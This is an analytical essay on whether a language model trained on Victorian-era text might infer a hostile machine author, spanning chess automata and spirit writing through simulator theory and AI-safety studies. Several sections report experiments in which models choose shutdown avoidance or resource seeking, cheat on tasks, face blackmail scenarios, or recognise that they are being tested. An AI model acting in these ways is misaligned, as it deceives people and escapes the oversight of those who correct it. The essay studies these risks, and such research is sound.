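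*Reading Note G*, a scholarly article on Ada Lovelace's notes, treats them as an account of humans and machines writing together. On that view, a predictor trained on Lovelace's notes might attribute flawless tables at the back of a physics treatise to a calculating engine, but it would still attribute the physics to the person who had ordered the calculations.

The most famous supposed thinking machine of the age was the Turk, a figure in Turkish dress that played chess at a large cabinet with a human player hidden inside. Wolfgang von Kempelen built it in 1769, and it toured Europe and later the United States. In Leipzig in 1784, it also answered spectators' questions by pointing to letters on a board.

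Edgar Allan Poe tried to prove that a mind was guiding the Turk, Maelzel's chess-playing machine, in an 1836 essay that Pollin (1997) reprints in *April 1836 (Texts)*. He argued that a machine like Babbage's could calculate because each step follows inevitably from the one before, but that no chess move follows inevitably from the last. He also noticed that when an opponent took back a move before the Turk's arm had begun to respond, the arm stayed still, even though Maelzel had his back turned. Poe concluded that somebody else had to be looking at the board. The New-York Spectator's *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player* gave another clue, which was that an attendant named Schlumberger was always missing during the game.

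The Turk was the clearest case in which people took a machine to be intelligent, but a hidden man operated it. The son of a former owner had published the secret by 1857, so the 1890 model's training data could include it. A predictor that learned from this case would treat a hoaxer as a likely explanation for any book presented as the work of a machine.

Two details in Poe's essay weaken this reassurance. He complained that most people thought the Turk was a pure machine, which means many readers were willing to believe in a thinking machine if they saw one. He also claimed that a real chess machine would win every game, because the principle that let it play at all could be extended to let it always win. By that reasoning, the Turk's occasional defeats were evidence that a man controlled it, and winning every game would have suggested a machine. A predictor that applied the same rule to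 books might treat an error-free treatise as slight evidence of a machine author.

### Machines that produced text

The most relevant machines in these texts are those that write. In the third part of Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), a professor shows Gulliver a wooden frame twenty feet square, covered with every word in the language. Forty pupils turn iron handles to shuffle the words, then read the lines and dictate any fragment that might form part of a sentence. The professor has filled several large volumes with these fragments and wants public money to build five hundred more frames. He promises that even an ignorant person could use the method to write books on philosophy or mathematics. Swift was mocking the professor, whose frame has no mind or aim and whose pupils do all the reading and choosing.

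Real machines also wrote or displayed text, though a person had composed every word in advance. In the 1770s, the Jaquet-Droz family built a clockwork figure that could write a text by hand, letter by letter, from instructions coded on a wheel. Poe's essay describes a mechanical magician made by Maillardet. A spectator chose a medallion engraved with a question and put it in a drawer, and the magician waved his wand until two doors opened to display an answer.

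John Clark's Eureka came closer to composing something itself. Clark, an inventor and printer from Somerset, worked on it for thirteen years and exhibited it in London in 1845. It had six drums, each set with rows of wires whose lengths spelled out Latin words. The mechanism pushed each drum and let it spin, so where it stopped depended on things like friction and temperature. Wooden staves printed with the alphabet then dropped onto the wires until a line of verse appeared in the windows. One line, in Clark's translation, reads "martial encampments foreshow many oppositions abroad".

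The drums could produce 26,265,600 different lines, and showing them all at about a minute each would have taken about fifty years. Every line had the same pattern of adjective, noun, adverb, verb, noun and adjective, and Clark chose the words so that any combination would scan. He took that pattern, and some of the vocabulary, from tables that John Peter published in 1677. A reader who knew no Latin could use those tables to produce any of 531,441 lines by choosing six digits.

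Clark claimed more for his machine than its output might suggest. Sharples recounts that Clark described each line as "conceived in the mind of the machine" before the staves displayed it, though he added "if the expression be allowable". He imagined it composing thousands of verses at night with nobody present, and suggested combining it with a recent talking automaton so that it could speak its sentences spontaneously. Yet he ranked it far below an animal because it had "no volition or intention" and no awareness of its own existence.

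Clark's contemporaries took his machine even less seriously as an author. P. A. Nuttall wrote to *The Athenaeum* that any schoolboy could do the same by drawing words from six piles of paper. A visitor, William Hodgson, found little sense in the verses and suspected that the machine's range was smaller than Clark claimed. *Punch* joked that the public schools had ordered several double-barrelled models to do their pupils' Latin exercises. The debate was about whether boys should spend years learning to do something a machine could do, and nobody seems to have worried that the machine might have desires of its own.

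Eureka is nonetheless the strongest evidence in the old material that a machine could write something new, but it should affect few of a good predictor's predictions. If a prompt credits a text to Clark's machine, the best continuation is another gloomy line of six Latin words. A treatise on electricity looks nothing like such a line, so the chance that any such device produced it is practically zero.

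### Which combinations would matter

The table compares these beings and machines on the points that a machine author would need to satisfy.

| Being or machine | Writes? | Pursues goals? | Deceives? | Exceeds people? | Presented as real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golem | no, mute | usually obeys orders | no | in strength | by some tellers |
| Olimpia | no | no | her makers do | no | no |
| Frankenstein's creature | letters and inscriptions | yes | yes | in strength and endurance | no |
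| Hadaly | speaks words written by people | unclear | passes for a woman | no | no |
| Moxon's chess-player | no | yes | no | in strength | no |
| Butler's machines | may one day speak | not clearly | no | yes, in future ages | as a satirical forecast |
| Eliot's machines | no, silent | no | no | yes, in the future | as a passing fancy |
| Babbage's planned engine | numbers and symbols | no | no | in calculation | yes, but unbuilt |
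| The Turk, as audiences saw it | spelled out answers | tried to win | its exhibitors did | beat most opponents | yes, until exposed |
| Swift's engine | broken sentences | no | no | no | no |
| Clark's Eureka | lines of Latin verse | no | no | in speed | yes |

Frankenstein's creature has nearly all the relevant traits, but it is fictional. Eureka was a real machine with no mind or purpose. The Turk had the most worrying combination of traits, because people saw a real machine that answered questions and played to win, but by 1890 it was regarded as a fraud. Butler's machines surpass people, though only in a distant future.

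Fiction does very little to raise the prior probability of a machine author, so the last column matters most. One reliable newspaper report of an engine whose letters had fooled its correspondents would raise that probability more than any number of novels. No such report could have been true before 1890, but if a single modern article about chatbots leaked into the corpus, it could have the same effect, because it would describe a real machine that writes and perhaps deceives.

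The works could also influence a predictor in combination. It might take the ability to write from Eureka, superiority from Butler and malice from Shelley. But each author describes a different machine, and none gives a reason to expect one machine to have all three qualities, especially in 1889.

### What a 1930 cutoff adds

A 1930 cutoff, like that of the model talkie, brings these qualities closer together. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920 and translated into English in 1923, introduced the word "robot". Its robots, artificial workers who look human, print leaflets declaring mankind their enemy, then kill every human but one. None of the earlier machines wrote and distributed a text in pursuit of a hostile goal. The play is still fiction, but it gave journalists a name for any machine that seemed to act by itself.

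Real machines had improved as well. By 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo had built a device that could play the chess ending of king and rook against a lone king and always win. It would have met Poe's test for a true chess machine, though only in that ending. In 1928 a metal man called Eric, with "RUR" on its chest, opened an exhibition in London with a speech whose words people supplied.

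A predictor that had read about all this would have better grounds than the 1890 model for believing in a machine author. But no machine of the 1920s could have written a page of physics, and a well-informed reader of the time would have known that. The extra forty years of text probably raise the probability the predictor gives to a machine author, but from a very low base. They may matter more when a user asks for a character, because the predictor would have a popular example of how a hostile robot speaks.

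### Spirits, demons and revelation

Many old books treat spirits, demons and God as real, active in the present and able to dictate text. Joseph Smith published the *Book of Mormon* in 1830 and said he had translated it from ancient scripture by divine power. In 1873 a Vermont printer, T. P. James, published an ending to Dickens's unfinished last novel and credited it to the author's spirit. John Ballou Newbrough said that angels had controlled his hands as he typed *Oahspe* (1882), a new bible of several hundred pages.

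Even a supernatural work on electricity would have fit the period. In 1853 the American spiritualist John Murray Spear announced that spirits, including Benjamin Franklin's, were giving him plans for an electrical machine, and his followers built it. The 1890 model's corpus contains many claims of spirit authorship and practically none that a machine had written a work of science, so if the model had to predict a nonhuman author for the treatise, Franklin's spirit would be a much more familiar candidate than a thinking machine.

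But a predictor has to predict the text that actually follows a claim of spirit authorship, and people wrote all of that text, so it need not share the writers' beliefs. People had also exposed many frauds. In 1876 the zoologist Ray Lankester snatched a slate from the medium Henry Slade in London and found a message already on it before the spirits had supposedly begun to write. A court convicted Slade, though he later escaped on a technicality. The eminent naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace testified in his defence, so a glowing review from an eminent physicist would not rule out a hoax. The most likely continuation of a treatise by Franklin's ghost would be a medium's vague remarks about vital currents, which would be useless but fairly safe.

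This protection weakens if the prompt makes clear that the physics is correct. A medium who could imitate Franklin's style still could not dictate correct equations that no living physicist knew. If the user adds reports from laboratories that have repeated the experiments, any explanation that still involves a spirit requires one that really knows more than people do.

Such a spirit could be hostile. In 1659 the scholar Meric Casaubon published records of conversations that John Dee, an Elizabethan mathematician, believed he had held with angels. Casaubon accepted that spirits had spoken but argued that they were devils. His readers already knew from the Bible that Satan could disguise himself as an angel of light. The Devil would get a yes in every column of the table, since he could dictate through people, had aims, lied and exceeded human intelligence, and many readers believed he existed.

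The earlier invented example of the barely possible treatise shows what difference spirits could make. With human and AI authors at 10⁻¹² each and the hoax cut to 10⁻¹³, the posterior for an AI was about 48%. If nine in ten such AIs are hostile, the probability of a hostile author is about 43%. Adding spirits at 10⁻¹⁰ lowers the posterior for an AI to about 1%, and the posterior for a spirit is nearly 98%. If one spirit in ten is a deceiver, the probability of a hostile superhuman author falls from 43% to about 11%. If half are deceivers, it rises to about 50%.

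A predictor that turned to spirits first would be safer only if it predicted that most of them are honest, or that even the liars write no better than a medium. It is hard to say what a predicted demon would put in a physics book. Old texts describe devils who tempt people into sin or false doctrine, and a modern user might notice that kind of manipulation more easily than a plausible error in an equation.

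Belief in spirits also survived well past 1890. The physicist Oliver Lodge, a pioneer of radio, published what he took to be messages from his dead son in *Raymond* (1916), so a 1930 corpus would include an expert on electricity vouching that the dead could dictate messages.

In its broadest form, the knowledge claim is that merely having the concept of a hostile superhuman mind makes a predictor unsafe. If so, no historical cutoff would help, because the concept is much older than any machine. Removing every golem, automaton and thinking engine from the corpus would still leave the Devil in the Bible and *Paradise Lost*. Anyone defending a narrower claim about artificial minds would have to explain why an artificial deceiver is more dangerous to imagine than a supernatural one, even though Victorian readers had far more reason to believe in the Devil than in an artificial deceiver.

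## From a machine in a story to a machine that speaks

Suppose a user gives the 1890 model the opening of a novel instead of the title page of a treatise. In it, an inventor leads his dinner guests to a brass automaton, opens its chest to show that nobody is inside, and asks it a question. The automaton speaks next, but a person wrote the novel, so the model has to predict what a Victorian novelist would make an automaton say.

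An automaton in a novel could speak every line on a page without raising the predictor's probability that a machine wrote the page above one in a trillion. The novelist chooses the automaton's aims, writes its lines to suit the plot, and decides its fate. The novelist's knowledge also limits the automaton's. If it announces that it has discovered the true nature of electricity, the novelist will probably have someone interrupt before it can explain, because the novelist doesn't know the explanation. Even a predictor that could work out the physics should omit the explanation, because the novelist would have.

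If the predictor treated a real machine as the author, it would have to forecast what that machine would choose to write given what it knew, and the machine might aim the text at the people reading the output. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a pure predictor would never do something like turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would. A predictor forecasting a novelist's text would at most produce a scene in which an automaton tries to do so.

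The hardest case is a novel written as a machine's memoir. Its text could look just like that of a real machine author, so the predictor has to rely on what it has learned about who writes such books. In an old corpus, humans wrote all of them. A modern corpus also contains text that begins "As an AI" and was written by an AI, so for a predictor trained on it, that opening is much stronger evidence of a machine author.

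### Models as simulators of characters

According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, people who worried about advanced AI in the 2010s argued over three designs: an agent that pursues a goal by itself, a genie that carries out orders, and an oracle that answers questions. In the September 2022 essay *Simulators*, a writer called Janus argued that language models such as GPT are simulators rather than any of these three, and that agents are among the things they simulate.

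Bereska and Gavves (2023) hypothesise in *Taming Simulators* that a model optimised strongly enough to predict text will simulate the processes that produced it. They call what it simulates simulacra. Some simulacra have no goals, such as the stream and sunlight a model produces when asked to describe a forest. If asked for a speech in favour of recycling, the model produces a speaker who wants something, which they call an agentic simulacrum.

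The simulator need not share its characters' goals. In an example from Bereska and Gavves, enemies harm the hero of a story but help the simulator predict the text, because they fit the usual shape of a story. The two also write that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of skill. The novelist's ignorance therefore limits the automaton only if the model is simulating the novelist.

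If Hubinger and colleagues are right, a large model writing an automaton's lines should also be simulating the novelist behind them. They think it implausible that such a model simulates a single actor at a time instead of the wider world. A weaker model might just learn how automata talk in books, without simulating a novelist. Both models would write much the same lines in an ordinary novel. They would differ when a user asked the automaton for something no novelist could supply, such as the correct equations. The simulator account alone isn't enough to tell whether a given model would simulate the novelist or only the automaton's speech.

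A character can also affect a reader without being an author. Bereska and Gavves warn that simulacra might break out of their simulation, and cite a Google chatbot that convinced an engineer in 2022 that it was sentient and asked for his help. "Break out" is a strong term, because all that came out of the conversation was the engineer's belief. But he acted on that belief, and a novelist's automaton could lead a lonely reader to act in the same way.

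### How the character becomes the speaker

A few changes of format can remove the novelist, and one is to drop the narrator. Old books contain plenty of plays, catechisms and philosophical dialogues, so the 1890 model could easily continue a page on which each speech follows a speaker's name. If the user types the inventor's questions and the model supplies the automaton's answers, an imagined playwright still chooses the answers but no longer controls the plot. For example, the playwright can't have someone faint at a dramatic moment if the user keeps asking about electricity.

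The user might then write "you are a machine". A pure predictor has no built-in reason to take "you" to mean itself. In a Victorian text, these words might be an insult to a dull clerk, whose reply would be the likely continuation. A model trained on recent web pages has probably learned from transcripts in which a real AI system responds to an instruction like this. Hubinger and colleagues consider it highly unsafe to ask a predictor for what follows the label "AI:". The 1890 model has no established meaning for that abbreviation, and even the label "Automaton:" would suggest a play.

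After post-training, users no longer have to set the scene, because developers have trained the model on a large number of exchanges in which the same speaker answers. Hubinger and colleagues count fine-tuning as another form of conditioning, in which the training examples narrow down the text that the model predicts. Bereska and Gavves see reinforcement learning as creating an agent on top of the simulator, separate from the characters that arise during prediction. If the conditioning view is right, a fine-tuned Victorian model might still be predicting the lines a playwright would give an automaton, but if the agent view is right, its answers come from an agent that training created.

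In either case, rewards weaken the imagined author's influence. If developers reward correct answers about electricity, an automaton that bluffs will score badly, and training will favour whatever makes the answers right. The character may keep the manner of a stage automaton but no longer share the playwright's ignorance. Developers might also connect the model to other software, which could turn a line of dialogue such as "I have written to the bank" into a real letter.

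A historical cutoff offers little protection at this point. If the developers identify the speaker as a machine in every post-training example, the 1890 model's tiny prior for a machine author hardly matters.

### What models learn from reading about AI

Tice and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether text about machines affects a model that speaks as one. They trained each model from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens of "midtraining" that added longer documents, higher-quality text and some multiple-choice questions. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the team could not afford to repeat the runs to measure how much the results vary by chance.

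One model was trained on the unfiltered web text. Another was trained after a blocklist removed documents that mentioned AI companies, technical terms such as "large language model", or famous fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The blocklist also removed documents that combined an intelligent entity, such as a robot, with a word like "kills" or "deceives". The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of the remaining text. They deliberately made the filter broad, and it also flagged a podcast whose guest claimed that humans would fight any other species as intelligent as themselves.

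Two more models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. These documents made up about 1% of each model's training tokens. The AI systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions. Each included a statement that the model was an AI, a description of a situation and two possible actions. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, would always help with many different goals. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions based on articles. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect carried over.

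The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column is for post-trained models given an instruction saying they were helpful, honest and harmless AI assistants.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus bad examples | 51% | 40% | 21% |
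| Unfiltered, plus good examples | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, plus good examples | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Adding good examples helped far more than filtering out discussion of AI. The model trained on the good examples was also trained on unfiltered web text about evil machines, yet it chose the misaligned action much less often than the filtered model. This is evidence against the knowledge claim, at least in its broad form. Tice and colleagues point out that many of their good documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it, while the filtered model's training data included very few examples of an AI facing such a choice.

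The bad examples had a weaker and less regular effect, adding six percentage points on the article questions and nothing on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model that had read them throughout its training chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model did. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. Timing also mattered. When bad examples made up half of a final billion tokens, added after midtraining, the rate of misaligned choices rose to 73.5%, and it was still 43% after post-training. A few novels scattered through an old corpus are far less concentrated than that.

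The researchers also varied what they told the post-trained models about themselves, which bears more directly on the dispute. When they added "You are an AI assistant" to bare instructions, the unfiltered model's misaligned choices rose from 35% to 41% on the article questions and from 29% to 39% on the textbook questions. The filtered model's stayed at 31% on the article questions and rose from 25% to 26% on the textbook questions. The label mainly affected the model trained on text about AI, as we would expect if the authorship claim were true.

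This evidence is limited, though. The label made no difference to the model that had read bad examples throughout its training. All of these models had already learned to answer as assistants, and many of the questions describe an AI's situation, so the speaker's identity was not an open question even without the label.

### Doubts about the effect

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a follow-up with a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, another on the same number of bad ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but not in safety. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the models' scores fell in the expected order, but with smaller gaps.

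The pattern did not hold on more realistic tests. In conversation, the models given either set of documents did at least as well as those given none, and neither set was consistently better. The model with the good documents did better in a scenario that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, while the one with the bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that exposure to documents about misalignment may have made the subject more salient to the models, however the stories ended.

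The effect is clearest when the test closely resembles the documents. A Victorian treatise on electricity resembles neither a story about an automaton nor a question about whether an AI should avoid shutdown, so these results give little reason to expect the old stories to affect how a predictor continues one.

In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about the future of AI, argues that post-training matters much more than stories. It notes that Claude behaves mostly like the assistant it was trained to be and seems to share its maker's interest in animal welfare, which few fictional robots do. It also discusses an Anthropic experiment in which Claude was trained on fake documents saying that Claude often cheats on tasks. Claude then cheated more, but even simple post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most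 of the increase. A commenter objected that a model might fall back on characters from pretraining in situations that post-training did not cover.

Tice and colleagues have changed their account of how long the effects last. In a December 2025 post, they reported that further harmless training moved models back towards their behaviour before post-training. In the February 2026 version of their paper, they found no such return after about 730 million tokens of this training. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Alexander Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, calls the idea that stories about bad AI produce bad AI "pretty hypothetical".

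### How little text can change the speaker

A model's assumed identity can shift without anyone naming a new one. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) reports that training on outdated bird names made a model answer as if it were in the nineteenth century.

The reasoning about authors offers one explanation. Suppose a nineteenth-century writer is ten times as likely as a modern one to use a particular old name. If each name counted as separate evidence, six of them would multiply the odds of a nineteenth-century speaker by a million. In practice the names are not independent evidence, because a modern collector of old bird books would use all six. But when every training example fits the same period, a nineteenth-century speaker is a simpler explanation than a modern one with a peculiar habit.

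The model's knowledge, including of the twentieth century, was much the same as before, but it predicted a different kind of speaker. This fits the authorship claim and suggests one way post-training could go wrong. Developers might never tell a Victorian model that it is a machine, yet train it on examples in which the speaker has no body, never tires and answers ten thousand letters a day. An automaton might fit those examples best.

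Tice and colleagues saw a related shift when they trained their four main models on narrow sets of bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. Every model became misaligned on unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Good examples in pretraining did not reliably prevent this. After training on risky financial advice, the model with those examples recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

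The filter didn't either, although it had removed most of the text about AI. Reckless financial advisers are a familiar human type, and a model doesn't need science fiction to imitate one. However, the filtered model had seen AI assistants during post-training, so this result cannot show that human examples alone are enough.

### Human schemers in old books

Old books are full of characters who lie and manipulate. Iago ruins Othello with a few hints and a handkerchief. In Wilkie Collins's *The Woman in White* (1860), Count Fosco helps to steal a woman's identity and fortune. If the danger lies in a predictor speaking as a scheming character, removing every automaton from the corpus would leave most of the schemers in place. The reader who objected to the AI Futures Project's argument compared chatbots that encourage people's delusions to Iago.

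The usual reply is that a human schemer has human abilities. Fosco knows the chemistry of his time, can be in only one place, and has to sleep. A predictor that continues in his voice should produce the advice of a clever and dishonest man, and people have long experience with such men. Nobody can put a comparable limit on what a superhuman machine might devise, and this difference supports the greater trust that Hubinger and colleagues place in human writing.

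But the limit applies to the person the model predicts. The software doesn't need sleep, and a company could run thousands of copies of Fosco at once. Hubinger and colleagues say that hundreds of people imitating a malign superintelligence could pose an existential risk. Training with rewards can also give a human character, like an automaton, more knowledge than any real person has.

A human character might even react to being simulated. Hubinger and colleagues imagine someone running a company by having a model continue an interview with Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might notice that his answers were steering a real business and conclude that he was in a simulation. The researchers don't know what he would do next. If Fosco reached the same conclusion, he would presumably try to profit from it.

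Old automata therefore add little to what a predictor can learn about deceit, but some of them add a character whose abilities can exceed human limits. If a user asks Fosco for physics a century ahead of its time, the predictor must either make him fail or write something out of character. Butler's readers would expect more of a machine from the distant future. While the predictor is still modelling a novelist's writing, neither character can supply the physics. Once post-training has removed the novelist, the machine is a more natural role than Fosco for a model that uses everything it can work out, because the machine is supposed to be superior to humans.

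### Giving a Victorian model a machine's label

Tice and colleagues told the models they tested that they were AIs, so writing about AI described the speaker. The 1890 model isn't told this before post-training, and while it continues the treatise, stories about automata describe someone other than the speaker. How real old-text models describe themselves and whether one could work out unaided that it is a machine are separate questions.

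The quantities also differ. Talkie's corpus has 260 billion tokens, and 1% of a corpus that size would be 2.6 billion tokens, or about 26,000 books the length of *Frankenstein* at roughly 100,000 tokens each. Fiction about artificial minds from before 1900 surely falls far short of that, even with many reprints.

The effect of a label would depend on its wording. To a Victorian, "intelligence" often meant news, so "an artificial intelligence" might suggest a false report. A "computer" was a person who did calculations, and a model with that label would probably answer as a clerk. "Automaton" or "thinking machine" would evoke the stories, but the artificial beings in them behave differently from one another. Olimpia would say "Ah, ah!", Frankenstein's creature would argue and threaten, and the Turk would answer as the man hidden in its cabinet.

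With so little information about how to act, a model playing a Victorian automaton might behave erratically until post-training gave it a clearer character. The filtered model from Tice and colleagues scored worse than the unfiltered one on tests of unpleasant personality traits, and its answers were generally closer to random choice. The researchers think it had a poor idea of how an AI system should behave.

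Developers can attach a character even to a meaningless label. Tice and colleagues wrote 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose name was an invented marker, and added them to the midtraining of a filtered model. When told that it was this being, the model chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model did. The result is tentative, but it suggests that a model can learn how to behave under a label that ordinary text never used. Stories about a malicious being could presumably teach a model to behave badly in the same way.

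Fiction was a weak way of teaching it, however. The researchers also rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include kind AI systems, and gave Huckleberry Finn a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. Both kinds of story worked much less well than documents that described AI decisions directly. The researchers think one reason may be that novels devote so many words to plot, scenery and other characters. Murderous machines in Victorian novels may therefore teach a model little about how to behave too, though the comparison did not include any.

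A test of the label could extend the comparison between corpora with and without artificial beings by training two Victorian models on each. Post-training would present one model in each pair as a human correspondent and the other as an automaton, with otherwise identical examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stories raised the rate of harmful answers from 5% to 6% for the correspondent and from 10% to 30% for the automaton. That would support the authorship claim, because the stories would matter mainly when they described the speaker. A rise of 20 points for both would support the knowledge claim. If the automaton gave harmful answers 30% of the time with or without the stories, the cause would be the label, or what the model had learned from people like Fosco.

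## Inferring machine authors that the corpus never described

Even if the developers of the 1890 model delete every mention of automatons, golems and thinking engines from its corpus, the model might still infer a machine author from other evidence. Hubinger and colleagues discuss four possible sources: a request about a later time, a prompt recognizable as one, the model's own output, and the fact that the model exists. They were considering models trained on modern data, and each source works differently for a model trained on old text.

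### Conclusions from scattered facts

Deleting an idea helps only if the model can't rebuild it from what is left. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2026) describes how a model can reach a conclusion that takes reasoning, even when the steps appear in neither its prompt nor its answer. For example, a model asked for an immediate answer can name Camilo José Cela as the winner of the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. It has probably never read about her birth year and his prize together, so it must have combined the two facts itself.

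*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could recover a censored fact from hints spread across many documents. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five cities identified only by labels such as "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but no document said so, and every known city in its examples was at least 2,000 kilometres away. After training on 5,045 examples per labelled city, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers instead put up to 200 examples in the prompt, the models essentially failed, which suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the answer during training.

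Models can also combine many weak clues. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time from one that lands heads 70% of the time. After training on individual flips, 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4 gave probabilities that pointed to the right coin.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both, so today's much stronger models are probably better still. But the researchers thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the far more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

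The Paris result also relied on GPT-3.5's training data containing a great deal about Paris, so the model only had to match a new name to a city it had already learned about. The 1890 model would lack that kind of background on machine authors if the automata were deleted from its corpus. Similarly, a model trained without any mention of Paris could still use the distances to work out roughly where City 50337 lies, but it couldn't infer what people eat there. In a harder task, where the examples gave the hidden pattern no name, GPT-3.5 beat the baseline but still did poorly.

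### Requests about later times

If a user dates the title page 1989, the 1890 model has to predict a century that its corpus doesn't cover. The corpus describes telegraphs, ever better engines and looms controlled by punched cards, and a good forecaster might extend those trends to machines that write. Hubinger and colleagues add that as a model predicts further ahead, even less improbable requests can lead it to attribute the result to a deceptive machine, because later worlds probably contain more powerful AI.

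But a model trained on no text from the future may treat a document dated 1989 as more likely to be something a Victorian wrote and set in that year, and predict that instead of real text from 1989. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that the models of 2023 mostly worked this way. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the real present even when the prompt gave a different date. Text-davinci-002 often classified a newspaper excerpt as inauthentic if its date fell after 2022, but accepted the same excerpt with an earlier date. The evidence was messy, since the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it dated 2100, and it did not treat snow in New York in July as a sign that an article was inauthentic.

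A Victorian corpus contains plenty of examples of such fiction. In Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), set in Boston in the year 2000, music reaches people's homes by telephone, but human musicians play it. A predictor that treated the 1989 treatise as such a romance would be safe but useless to a physicist.

The user can accidentally lead the model to treat a 1989 date as genuine rather than as part of a Victorian romance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 1890 model gives a 5% chance that the date is genuine, and a 2% chance that a genuine book from 1989 has a machine author. The overall chance of a machine author is then 0.1%, compared with the one in a trillion it gave for 1889. The user then adds a page of correct advanced physics. If one in ten genuine 1989 books would contain such a page, but only one in a million Victorian romances would, the odds that the date is genuine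 rise to more than 5,000 to 1, and the chance of a machine author rises to nearly 2%.

Keeping the date at 1889 doesn't entirely prevent this inference. The obvious explanation for a book fifty years ahead of its time might be that someone wrote it fifty years later and gave it a false date. The model can consider this only if it thinks later books could have entered its data. Hubinger and colleagues expect a model to be somewhat uncertain about when its data collection stopped, but a model that learned a strict limit of 1890 would rule out this explanation.

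Developers might remove that limit to get real forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on texts in date order, so that the model always predicts forwards, or labelling every text with its date and source. Either method could make the 1890 model better at forecasting 1950, but also more likely to predict machine authors in that year. A strong forecaster could infer them from the same looms and engines that Butler started from, though a weak one would probably need him to suggest the idea.

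### Prompts that look like prompts

Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model given a very unlikely text may infer that somebody wrote it to get a prediction. The model might then continue the text as the writer of the prompt would. If the prompt is a title page followed by glowing reviews, for example, the model might add another review. The researchers consider this more of a nuisance than a danger, and expect developers to fix it for commercial reasons.

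Modern models can reasonably infer that a text is a prompt for a machine, because their training data probably contain many prompts and the outputs that followed. An 1890 corpus has examination papers, prize competitions and parlour games in which one player continues another's story. If a model trained on that corpus inferred that someone had set the treatise as an exercise, it would predict a human candidate's answer.

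Recent models are sensitive to this kind of evidence. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, call a model situationally aware if it is aware that it is a model and can recognise whether it is being tested or in real use. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), researchers found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify the precise purpose of an alignment test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple probes separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

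This awareness seems to grow with model size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that it follows a power law across families of open-weight models, but cautions that familiarity with published test questions could look the same. All these models were built when the web was full of writing about how people train and test language models, whereas nothing in a Victorian library explains what a test prompt is.

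A strong old-text model might still detect that a prompt is fake. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that users can reliably disguise prompts, because some things, such as the factors of a very large number, are much easier to check than to produce. The economist William Stanley Jevons gave a Victorian example in 1874, when he challenged his readers to find the two numbers whose product is 8,616,460,799. He thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know them. A user who fakes a letter from a reader who solved the problem has to supply the correct factors, because the model could detect wrong ones just by multiplying them.

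In practice, a modern user would more likely use an anachronistic word by mistake. Either way, the model has detected a forgery, and its corpus contains many human forgers. To infer a machine, it would need evidence that the forger was addressing one.

### The model's own prose

By page fifty of a long treatise, a predictor is continuing text that it mostly wrote itself. Hubinger and colleagues worry that it might notice. This depends on whether the model is better at producing realistic text or at detecting unrealistic text, and they expect detection to be easier. If the model believed it was predicting itself, almost any continuation would count as correct, because its prediction would also be the text it was predicting. They see little prospect of guaranteeing what it would do in that case.

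The mixed results on self-recognition leave open how likely this is. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested something close to it by training GPT-4o on the names and descriptions of invented chatbots, but on none of their conversations. When later given sample replies, GPT-4o could correctly name at least one of the chatbots. Earlier work had tested the opposite inference, from description to behavior. As *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on text saying that a chatbot called Pangolin speaks German, and the model answered in German when they prompted it as Pangolin.

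In both experiments, the model had a description it could match to the behaviour. The complete 1890 corpus describes some machine-made text, including the fragments from Swift's frame and the six-word verses from Clark's Eureka, but the treatise resembles neither. The treatise's flaws might be a repeated paragraph or a physical constant whose value changes between chapters, which a Victorian reader would attribute to the printer or to plagiarism.

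The signs become harder to explain away if a user keeps feeding finished research back into the model as a new starting point. Hubinger and colleagues think the model will eventually conclude, correctly, that a predictor like itself produced the research. They still call this dangerous, because the model may not expect such a predictor to be aligned.

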